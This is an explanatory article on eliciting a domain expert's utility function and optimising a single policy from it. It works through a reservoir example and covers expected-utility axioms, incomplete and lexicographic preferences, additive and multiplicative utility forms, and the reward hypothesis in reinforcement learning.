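# Eliciting a Utility Function from a Domain Expert to Compute a Single Optimal Policy

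## What does it mean to elicit a utility function and compute one policy from it?

Eliciting a utility function from a domain expert is a way to make decisions that involve conflicting goals. An analyst questions someone who knows the field, infers from the answers how that person trades one goal against another, and expresses those trade-offs as a mathematical function. A computer then searches for the course of action that scores highest on the function. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed early uses of the elicitation step, including airport planning in Mexico and ordering blood for a hospital. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, carried out both steps for allocating donor hearts in the United States and tested the resulting policy in simulation.

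A water reservoir is a common example in this field. Farmers downstream need water in the growing season, so the operator has to store it through winter and spring, but a full lake makes floods on the shore more likely. The turbines also need water, and not always in the same months as the crops. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers commonly approach such a problem. They assign a large penalty to a flood, a reward to power output and a penalty to unmet irrigation demand. They let a program find a way of running the dam, look at what it does, and change the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable.

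Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer sees only the results of the numbers tried so far, and an acceptable result may be far from the best one. They cite work on controlling a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. One team built a single reward by hand and got acceptable results. Another team later compared several utility functions for the same task, and some of these gave better control than the first team had reported. Elicitation replaces the guessed numbers with numbers inferred from an expert's answers, though the engineer still builds the model around them.

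### Objectives, policies and value vectors

An objective is a quantity that a decision should improve, measured on its own scale, such as megawatt-hours of electricity or the share of irrigation demand met. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, for example how far to open the gates in March when the lake is four-fifths full.

The usual model for step-by-step decisions under uncertainty is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has six parts:

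- the states that the system can be in (for the reservoir, the water level and the month);
- the actions open to the operator (how much water to release);
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action (rain supplies the chance here);
- the probabilities of the possible starting states;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later results count for less;
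- a reward function.

The multi-objective model differs from the single-objective one only in its reward function, which at each step returns a vector with one number per objective instead of a single number. For one month at the reservoir, the vector might contain the energy generated and the irrigation water delivered.

Adding up these lists over the whole run, with discounting, and averaging over everything that chance might do gives the policy's value vector:

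V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward vector of the first step, r₂ is that of the second, and E stands for the average. The result again has one number per objective, which is what the policy is expected to achieve on that objective.

With a single objective, each policy's value is one number, so any two policies can be compared directly. With several objectives, the value is a vector, and one policy can be better than another on energy but worse on irrigation. Some policies can still be ruled out without judging which objectives matter more. If policy X is at least as good as policy Y on every objective and better on at least one, then X Pareto-dominates Y, and nobody who wants more of each objective has a reason to choose Y. The policies that remain after the engineer discards all the dominated ones form the Pareto front, and dominance cannot be used to choose among them.

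The front can be large. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams in the Nile basin, with monthly release decisions for each dam over 20 years. The four objectives are irrigation shortfalls in Egypt, irrigation shortfalls in Sudan, a sufficient water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The best of the four methods compared ended with 327 policies on average, and the other three with between 9 and 51. The count partly reflects how finely a method samples the trade-offs, so it is a poor measure of how hard it is to choose a policy. But moving from one undominated policy to another improves some objective only by worsening another, and these objectives are divided among Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia.

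### A reservoir with three policies

A small invented case makes the arithmetic visible. A reservoir has two objectives, energy and irrigation, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and three candidate policies. Their outcomes are certain, so each policy simply delivers its value vector. (With chance in play, and a utility function that is not a plain weighted sum of the objectives, it can matter whether one averages the outcomes before or after applying the function.)

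Policy A favours the turbines and scores 0.9 on energy and 0.3 on irrigation. Policy B scores 0.6 on energy and 0.65 on irrigation. Policy C favours the farmers and scores 0.2 on energy and 0.95 on irrigation. A fourth policy at (0.5, 0.6) could be discarded because B beats it on both objectives, but none of A, B and C dominates another. Going from A to B gives up 0.3 of energy for 0.35 of irrigation, and going from B to C gives up another 0.4 of energy for 0.3 of irrigation. Whether either exchange is worth making depends on what somebody wants from the reservoir.

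A utility function supplies that information. It turns the results on all objectives into one number, higher for what the expert prefers. Replacing a vector by a single number in this way is called scalarisation, and the simplest version is a weighted sum:

u = w × energy + (1 − w) × irrigation

The weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses how much a unit of energy counts relative to a unit of irrigation. A weight of 0.5 means that going from 0 to 1 on the energy scale is worth the same as going from 0 to 1 on the irrigation scale. If the engineer had stretched one of the scales, the same preferences would require a different weight.

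| Policy | Energy | Irrigation | Utility as a function of w | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6w | 0.480 | 0.600 | **0.720** |
| B | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 − 0.05w | 0.635 | **0.625** | 0.615 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.75w | **0.725** | 0.575 | 0.425 |

C and B tie where 0.95 − 0.75w equals 0.65 − 0.05w, at a weight of about 0.43, and B and A tie at about 0.54. So C is best below 0.43, B between 0.43 and 0.54, and A above 0.54. Someone who says nothing about w has to keep all three. Together they are called a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function still considered possible. If w turns out to be below 0.5, the coverage set shrinks to B and C.

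B is best only in a range about 0.11 wide, so a modest error in the weight w can change which policy is chosen. At the upper end, A is best whether w is 0.6 or 0.9. The questioning therefore only has to place w in the right range, which is easier than finding its exact value.

### From questions to a policy

The first step is to choose the objectives. For the heart study, Zilberstein and colleagues worked with clinical experts to choose six, including the life-years gained per donor and the distance a donor heart travels. They put each objective on a scale from 0 to 1 and reversed the sign of the distance, so that a higher value was always better. If an objective is left out at this stage, none of the later questions will cover it. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control system with one objective for pollution across part of a city. The designers discover high levels around a school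 only when they see a map of the results, and they then have to split the objective in two.

The expert then answers a series of queries, often simply by judging which of two outcomes is better. Suppose the reservoir expert cannot name a weight but can compare outcomes, and that a weighted sum fits the expert's preferences. If the expert prefers 0.4 on energy and 0.7 on irrigation to 0.7 on energy and 0.4 on irrigation, the weight on energy is below 0.5. If the expert also prefers (0.8, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), that weight is above 0.44.

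Fitting the utility function means finding weights consistent with the expert's answers. Here any weight between 0.44 and 0.5 fits, such as 0.47. Optimisation then means finding the policy with the highest utility. At 0.47, B scores about 0.63, C 0.60 and A 0.58, and B also scores highest at every other weight in the interval.

The last step is to check the fitted function with the expert. The function predicts that this person prefers (0.9, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). If the expert disagrees, either one of the earlier answers was a mistake or a weighted sum is the wrong form for these preferences. In a 1965 study that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem fitted utility functions to twenty US Air Force pilots' judgments of the safety of landing conditions. They then asked each pilot to choose between the situations in forty pairs and compared the choices with the function's predictions. Zilberstein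 and colleagues asked each participant for ten extra comparisons for the same purpose. These checks test only the utility function, so even if the expert agrees with every prediction, the policy may still disappoint if the engineer's model of rainfall is wrong.

None of the queries in the example mentioned A, B or C, or asked when to open a gate. Zilberstein and colleagues insist on separating ends from means in this way. Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should come first, which in their view confuses the two. They instead ask about results for the whole transplant system and use the optimiser to determine which patient should get which heart. Their outcome profiles are hypothetical and need not be achievable by any existing policy, so the same utility function remains usable when the donor supply or the patient population changes.

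Elicitation also requires the expert to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. They add that decision analysts normally show people the alternatives before asking for preferences. With only three policies, the expert could just look at A, B and C and pick one. Elicitation is worth doing when there are too many policies to look at, or when the policies do not exist yet.

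### The people involved

The domain expert is the person whose preferences the utility function records. The engineer builds the model and runs the optimiser. The people who live with the outcome, in this case farmers, electricity customers and households on the shore, may never be consulted.

Early analysts questioned people close to the decision. In the Mexican study this was the country's Director of Airports, and in a New York study of response times it was a deputy fire chief. Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Although she had a liberal-arts degree and no scientific training, the assessment went smoothly. This and similar cases led him to suspect that a willingness to think hard about consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

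Sometimes the expert speaks for others. For a study of nuclear plants on the New England coast, Gros needed the preferences of environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups, and obtained them from individuals who knew each group's interests. He assessed a separate function for each group. Keeney explains in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* that the functions are kept separate because the parties to an environmental problem can hold very different preferences, and a utility function captures those of one party. The computed policy is therefore optimal for whoever answered the questions. In the reservoir example, the optimal policy is C if a farmers' representative answers and the fitted weight is 0.2, but A if the manager of the power station answers and the weight is 0.8.

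### When the utility function becomes known

Whether it makes sense to compute only one policy depends on when the preferences become available. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three scenarios.

In the known-weights scenario, which later authors call the known utility function scenario, the utility function is known before optimisation starts. Optimisation then returns one policy, which the operator carries out. Computing that policy can still be difficult, because the standard algorithms may not work when the utility function is not a weighted sum.

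In the unknown-weights (or unknown utility function) scenario, the utility function becomes known only after planning. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution, where the operator buys pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning every day may take too long, so the planner computes a coverage set in advance and uses each day's price to select a policy from it.

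The decision support scenario applies when nobody writes the utility function down. For example, a new train line might spoil a beautiful view, and the people responsible may be unable to put a number on that loss. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, mention a seriously ill patient who cannot state in advance how many side effects they would accept for a better chance of a cure. The computation again returns a coverage set, and the people concerned choose from it according to their preferences. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the user's ability to make the final decision as an advantage of computing several policies.

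Elicitation followed by optimisation tries to turn the second or third situation into the first by making the utility function explicit early enough for one policy to suffice. Hayes and colleagues add a scenario even closer to this approach, interactive decision support, in which the program queries the user while learning about the environment. It also ends in a single policy.

Hayes and colleagues do not recommend this approach for reservoirs, though. Water management is their example of decision support, because so many parties have a stake in a lake that capturing all their preferences accurately would be "difficult, if not impossible". They think it is better to compute a set of policies and let a local council or government choose. This is a serious objection to eliciting one function on behalf of everybody. It has less force where a single accountable person decides, and a council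 facing 327 policies would need help in any case. For large sets, Hayes and colleagues point to methods that model the user's utility function from comparison queries, so the user would still have to answer questions, but after the optimisation.

### Two fields

The questions come from decision analysis, which Keeney described as formalised common sense for problems too complex to handle informally. In his 1975 survey, it has four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. He considered the third step the weakest. The fourth was fairly straightforward once the others were done, because an analyst could calculate the expected utility of each alternative and compare them.

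That works for a short list of airport plans, but a reservoir has far too many possible policies to list. With ten water levels, twelve months and five gate settings, there are 5¹²⁰ of them, a number with 84 digits. Planning algorithms search such a space using a known model, while reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The idea of combining utility theory with planning dates back to at least 1974, when Oksman wrote a Harvard dissertation titled *Markov Decision Processes with Utility Independent Objective Functions*, which Keeney's survey cites.

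*Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) reports that research on reinforcement learning with several objectives has mostly focused on methods that produce many policies and leave the choice between them for later. In organ allocation, Zilberstein and colleagues found that earlier work optimised policies but took the utility function as given.

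## When can a single utility function represent an expert's preferences?

In the reservoir example, the expert supplied only the weight in a weighted sum. This assumed that a weighted sum fits the expert's preferences, but they may fit a different function or none. Decision analysis rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It gives the exact conditions under which a function exists such that ranking uncertain options by its average value matches a person's own ranking.

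### The four axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. A release policy is usually a lottery in this sense, because its energy and irrigation results depend on the rain. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The axioms are conditions on the expert's preferences, and they have to hold for all lotteries L, M and N:

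- Completeness: the expert prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then for some probability p the expert is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
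- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery N, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the expert prefers.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the expert always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on.

The proof also shows how to build the function. The analyst assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, which is 0 on both scales, and a utility of 1 to the best outcome, which is 1 on both scales. By continuity, the expert finds some gamble between these two outcomes exactly as good as policy B. If that gamble has a 65% chance of the best outcome, B has a utility of 0.65. Suppose the same method gives A a utility of 0.60 and C a utility of 0.55. The analyst can now predict how the expert will compare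 B with a coin toss between A and C. By independence, the analyst can replace A and C with their matching gambles, which makes the coin toss as good as a gamble with a 57.5% chance of the best outcome. That is less than 65%, so the expert has to prefer B.

Only the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u represents the expert's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive linear transformation. The claim that the step from C to B is twice the step from C to A is therefore meaningful, but the claim that B is 1.18 times as good as C is not. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, add that the numbers cannot be compared between people. A farmer and a power-station manager could answer every query identically even if one regards the worst outcome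 as a catastrophe and the other as a nuisance. Anyone who adds up several experts' functions has to choose the scales, because the experts' preferences do not determine them.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with A again but less money. Someone with several objectives can easily fall into such a cycle by judging each pair on whichever objective stands out. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, the next on safety and the last on beauty. Some philosophers think such judgements can be reasonable. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with.

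### Ranking outcomes and ranking lotteries

Decision analysts use the term "value function" for a weaker kind of function that only ranks sure outcomes. For any finite set of outcomes, a value function exists exactly when the preferences over them are complete and transitive. Any order-preserving transformation of it represents those preferences equally well, so the sizes of the gaps between its values are meaningless.

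Suppose the expert ranks B above A and A above C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for B, A and C represent this ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 1. With the first set, a coin toss between B and C has an average utility of 2, the same as getting A for certain. With the second, the average is 5.5, so the coin toss is better than A. The ranking of sure outcomes therefore doesn't determine whether the expert prefers A or the coin toss.

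This limits what the analyst can learn from the comparison queries in the reservoir example. Let v be the weighted sum with the expert's true weight. The square root of v ranks all sure outcomes in the same order as v, so no comparison of sure outcomes can distinguish the two functions. But they can rank risky options differently. For example, a coin toss between results with v = 0.9 and v = 0.1 has an average v of 0.50, so v ranks it above a sure result with v = 0.45. The average square root of v is 0.63 for the coin toss, and the square root for the sure result is 0.67, so the square root ranks the sure result higher. An engineer whose policies have uncertain outcomes needs a utility function, so the analyst has to ask the expert about lotteries or assume an attitude to risk.

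### An expert who cannot compare two outcomes

Suppose that raising the lake would yield more energy but submerge an old burial ground, and that the expert cannot say which outcome is better. This is different from indifference, and we can distinguish the two by adding a little energy to either outcome. An indifferent expert would then prefer that outcome, but an expert who finds the two incomparable still could not say which is better.

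*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate assumption. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed the first systematic theory without the axiom. Aumann thought none of the axioms described people accurately, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

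One reply is that people always end up choosing something. For economists who define preference as choice, completeness follows automatically, and a questionnaire with no "cannot say" option produces complete data from anybody. But most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and on that view a forced answer may not record any judgement. A more common reply, which Steele and Stefánsson trace to Richard Jeffrey, is that preferences can have gaps as long as the gaps could be filled without violating the other axioms.

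Later work replaces the single utility function with a set of them. The expert counts as preferring one lottery to another only if every function in the set agrees. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), proved that such a set exists whenever the remaining axioms hold and the outcomes form a compact metric space, a condition that two scales from 0 to 1 satisfy. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the set as a group of people with complete preferences who must be unanimous. The result does not hold in every setting. Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (1964), withdrew one of his theorems as first stated, and McCarthy and colleagues showed that the natural continuity condition guarantees a representation when the space of lotteries has finite or countable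 dimension, but not when the dimension is uncountable. The problem does not arise with a finite list of outcomes.

Incomplete preferences may still be enough to choose a policy. In the earlier example, the expert's two answers placed the weight on energy between 0.44 and 0.5. If the expert can say no more than that, A and C are incomparable, because C is better below about 0.48 and A is better above it. But B beats both across the whole range, so the engineer can still choose B. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, each of the three policies would be best for some weight, and the engineer would need an extra rule. One well-known rule is to pick the policy whose lowest expected utility is greatest. Here that is B, with a minimum of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for A and 0.50 for C. Steele and Stefánsson consider this rule arguably much too cautious, but the alternatives they list need further inputs,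 such as a degree of pessimism or of confidence, which the expert's preferences over outcomes don't provide.

### Absolute priority for safety

An expert may insist that dam safety comes first and that energy matters only between equally safe options. Such preferences are called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. They can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity.

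Suppose there are three outcomes: L is safe with high energy, M is safe with low energy, and N is a flood. The expert prefers L to M and M to N. Continuity requires some gamble between L and N to be exactly as good as M. No such gamble exists, because the expert chooses M over any gamble with a chance of a flood. A utility function representing these preferences would have to satisfy p·u(L) + (1 − p)·u(N) < u(M) for every probability p of L below 1. As p approaches 1, the left side approaches u(L), so u(L) could not exceed u(M). But the expert prefers L to M, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

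The standard reply is that hardly anyone follows such a rule. Steele and Stefánsson observe that many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. An operator who stores any water has likewise accepted some added flood risk for the sake of crops and power. If safety had strict priority, energy and irrigation would matter only when choosing between policies with exactly equal flood risk.

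If the expert still insists, a large finite weight often produces the same choices. Suppose energy runs from 0 to 1 and any two unequal flood probabilities among the candidate policies differ by at least 0.001. Subtracting more than 1,000 times the flood probability from the energy score then ranks these policies exactly as the expert does. The weight depends on the list of candidates, and a longer list may need a larger one. The mathematician Melvin Hausner offered a more faithful solution in the 1950s. He dropped continuity and obtained a utility with several components instead of a single number.

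Engineers more often express safety as a limit, such as a flood probability of at most 1%, and maximise energy within it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that a goal of this kind can break both independence and continuity. A reservoir version has three plans:

| Plan | Energy | Flood probability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Q | 0.9 | 1.5% |
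| R | 0.4 | 0.5% |

P is better than Q, because Q exceeds the limit. The preference reverses when a coin toss decides between each of them and R. The mixture of P and R has energy 0.45 and a flood probability of 0.75%. The mixture of Q and R is preferred because it has more energy, 0.65, and its flood probability of exactly 1% is within the limit. This reversal violates independence. The engineer can avoid the conflict by keeping the limit out of the utility function and using it to restrict which policies the optimiser may consider. Somebody then has to choose the limit, which can't be inferred from the queries about trade-offs.

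### Allais's choices

The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each lottery assigns a prize to every ticket:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. They take the certain $2,400 when they can have it, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept a slightly higher risk for the bigger prize. No utility function fits both choices. The first implies that

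0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0)

and the second implies the reverse. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in the last column, where the prize is the same within each pair, and under independence a shared prize should not matter.

Broome replies that the table describes the outcomes badly. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so it is a different outcome from winning nothing in L3. Once the description includes the regret, the choices are consistent with independence. But redescribing outcomes this way can make any preferences consistent, even cyclic ones, unless there is a principle for when to do it. Lara Buchak instead accepts that the choices violate independence. She replaces independence with a weaker axiom and adds a second function for how willing a person is to trade chances of something good against risks of something bad. An analyst who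 followed her would have to elicit that function too.

Others defend independence by considering choices made in stages. Suppose the person first learns whether the ticket is above 34. If it is, no choice remains. Otherwise, both problems leave the same choice between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the 34 tickets. Someone with Allais's preferences plans to take the sure money in one problem and to gamble in the other. If they then care only about the prizes still available, they will abandon one of the plans. Peter Hammond generalised this into an argument that only people who maximise expected utility can always count on carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. Critics such as Mark Machina and Edward McClennen answer that a person can resolve to stick to the plan. Hammond's argument matters more in practice here than in a one-off bet, because a reservoir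 policy sets in January what the operator will do in June. It gives a reason to point out a conflict with independence and ask the expert again, but it does not show that the expert's answers will satisfy independence.

### Conditions that simplify the function

An expert who satisfies all four axioms may still have a utility function that is practically impossible to measure. Six objectives at ten levels each give a million combinations to assess. Decision analysts therefore look for conditions that let them split the function into one small function per objective, and they use three main ones.

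Preferential independence concerns trade-offs between sure outcomes. Suppose the reservoir has a third objective, the lake level. Energy and irrigation are preferentially independent of the lake level if the expert would give up the same amount of energy for some extra irrigation whether the lake is high or low.

Energy is utility independent of irrigation if the expert's preferences among lotteries over energy, with irrigation held fixed, are the same at every level of irrigation. For example, an expert who prefers a sure 0.5 on energy to a coin toss between 0.2 and 0.9 when the fields are dry should also prefer it when they are well watered. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, notes that utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a lottery without uncertainty, but that the converse can fail. Energy can also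 be utility independent of irrigation without irrigation being utility independent of energy.

Additive independence is the strongest condition. It holds if the expert's preferences among lotteries depend only on the probabilities for each objective taken separately, so that it makes no difference which level of energy coincides with which level of irrigation. Fishburn, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), defined independence through indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that it yields the additive form:

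u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Each uᵢ is a utility function for one objective, equal to 0 at that objective's worst level and 1 at its best. The constants kᵢ sum to 1. Each kᵢ is the utility of having objective i at its best level and all the others at their worst. An analyst can measure kᵢ by asking the expert further questions.

*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, which Keeney published in 1971, introduced utility independence and treated the additive form as a special case. His *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gave conditions for the other common form:

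1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁)(1 + K·k₂·u₂) … (1 + K·kₙ·uₙ)

The constant K is greater than −1 and not zero. Setting every objective to its best level makes u and every uᵢ equal to 1, so K must satisfy 1 + K = (1 + K·k₁)(1 + K·k₂) … (1 + K·kₙ). K is positive if the kᵢ add up to less than 1, and between −1 and 0 if they add up to more than 1. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) made both forms standard tools.

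| Number of objectives | Condition | Form of u |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Additive independence | Additive |
| Two | Each objective is utility independent of the other | Additive or multiplicative |
| Three or more | One objective is utility independent of the rest, and every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest | Additive or multiplicative |

The last row requires as many checks as there are objectives, and none involves trading off more than two objectives at once. Sometimes fewer direct checks are enough. Suppose there are four objectives, and energy and irrigation as a pair are utility independent of the other two, as are irrigation and lake level. Keeney proved that when overlapping sets like these are utility independent, so are their union, intersection and differences. Energy, irrigation and lake level are therefore each utility independent, and the analyst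 doesn't need to ask the expert about them individually.

One further question decides between the two forms. The analyst offers the expert two coin tosses:

- The first gives the best level of both energy and irrigation on heads and the worst level of both on tails.
- The second gives the best energy with the worst irrigation on heads and the worst energy with the best irrigation on tails.

Each objective has a 50% chance of its best level in both tosses, so under additive independence the expert is indifferent between them. With two objectives, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second (k₁ + k₂)/2, so indifference means that k₁ + k₂ = 1. This single answer is enough to establish additive independence only if the utility independence conditions already hold. Otherwise, the expert would have to be indifferent for every choice of levels, not just the best and worst.

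A preference for the first toss makes K positive. Energy and irrigation are then complements, as they might be in a valley whose food factories need both crops and power. A preference for the second makes K negative. The objectives are then substitutes, and the expert mainly wants to avoid a year in which both fail. With two objectives the multiplicative form reduces to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁·u₂

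and it can change which reservoir policy is best. Let u₁ and u₂ simply equal the energy and irrigation scores, and treat the two objectives alike:

| Constants | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 (complements) | 0.468 | **0.531** | 0.421 |
| k₁ = k₂ = 0.5 (additive) | 0.600 | **0.625** | 0.575 |
| k₁ = k₂ = 0.7 (substitutes) | **0.732** | 0.719 | 0.729 |

B, the compromise, ranks first by a clear margin if the objectives are complements and last if they are substitutes. An analyst who assumed the additive form without asking about the coin tosses would recommend B in every row.

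The conditions do not always hold in practice. Keeney verified utility independence with the nurse who ordered blood, whose two objectives were to limit shortages and to limit the blood that went out of date, and he applied the two-objective theorem directly. For the Air Force pilots, Yntema and Klem used a more general form that had eight constants in addition to the three single-objective functions. The additive or multiplicative form would have had only three constants. Keeney thought that when the conditions fail only slightly, it could be reasonable to use the simple forms as approximations, or to fit different simple forms to different ranges of the objectives.

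### What a plain weighted sum adds

A weighted sum of the raw scores is additive, but it also assumes that every uᵢ is linear. An extra 0.1 on the irrigation score must then be worth the same to farmers whose crops are dying as to farmers who already have nearly all the water they want. The expert must also be risk-neutral on each objective, and so indifferent between meeting half the irrigation demand for certain and a coin toss between meeting all of it and none.

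Suppose instead that the first deliveries of water matter most, and that u₂ is the square root of the irrigation score. With weights of 0.5, A scores 0.72, B 0.70 and C 0.59. A overtakes B although the weights have not changed, because A's modest water deliveries bring more than half of the possible irrigation utility. Assuming that the utility functions are straight lines is separate from assuming additivity, and the analyst needs to ask the expert separate questions about it.

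Engineers like the weighted sum because, unlike a curved function, it gives the same answer whether they apply it before or after averaging or adding up rewards. For example, they can apply the weights to each month's reward vector and add up the results, or apply the weights once to the final value vector.

### Can every goal be written as a reward?

Standard planning and reinforcement learning programs need a single number at each step, so it matters whether every goal can be expressed that way. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They held that a scalar reward can represent weighted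 combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, contests their preference for scalar over multi-objective methods.

Formal results have since narrowed the dispute. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest experience and not on the whole history, cannot express some goals. Suppose the operator must open a sluice in June or in July but not in both, and the model's state records only the month. Rewards must make "June only" better than "both", so leaving the sluice closed in July must earn more than opening it. They must also make "July only" better than "neither", so opening it in July must earn more than leaving it closed. No reward can meet both conditions. Recording in the state what happened in June solves the problem. Abel, Dabney and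 colleagues also found efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward exists for a given task and construct it if it does.

Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories of observations and actions. If these satisfy the four axioms, a reward always exists in a trivial sense, since the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings. But that reward may depend on everything that came before. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories has to multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends on the step and not on the histories. The five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

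u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step, γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, and h is the rest of the history. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The sluice rule breaks the fifth axiom, because opening in June reverses the preference about July, and no discount can do that.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that if we accept it, we can no longer express goals involving incomparable or incommensurable values. Miura proved in 2022 that vectors of Markov rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar ones. Bowling and colleagues accept this but point out that the additional goals violate at least one of the axioms. The disagreement is therefore about whether an expert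 with such goals is making a mistake, which the theorems do not settle.

Having several objectives does not by itself rule out a single utility function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues against the reward hypothesis but concedes that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number, and that weights that change with circumstances can be made part of the state. It objects to drives that work as minimum requirements, on the grounds that they violate independence. This seems right for only some of them. A utility function with a step in it can represent a minimum for each year's irrigation, but a minimum for the average, or for the probability of success, produces the same preference reversal as the flood limit.

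Other goals can be represented if the state includes more information. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1, with a heavy penalty on the variance of the total. It should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if the state includes the first result. The reservoir engineer has the same problem if the elicited function is curved and applies to a whole year's energy, because the right release in October then depends on how much energy the turbines have produced since January. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a running stock to the state, so that a program can pursue goals like keeping a total within a range. Abel and Ho also stress that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and that two reward functions express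 the same goal if they rank the policies identically.

Enlarging the state does not help when the preferences run in a circle, which can happen when an engineer pools the answers of several consistent people. Suppose the power company ranks the reservoir policies A, B, C, the farmers' association ranks them B, C, A, and the households on the shore rank them C, A, B. Two of the three parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) analyses what happens when a program fits a reward to pooled comparisons like these. For any scalar reward, the differences between A and B, B and C, and C and A add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, as the pooled preferences require. Describing the options in more detail can even expose a cycle that a coarser description had hidden.

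## How does an analyst measure the function by interviewing the expert?

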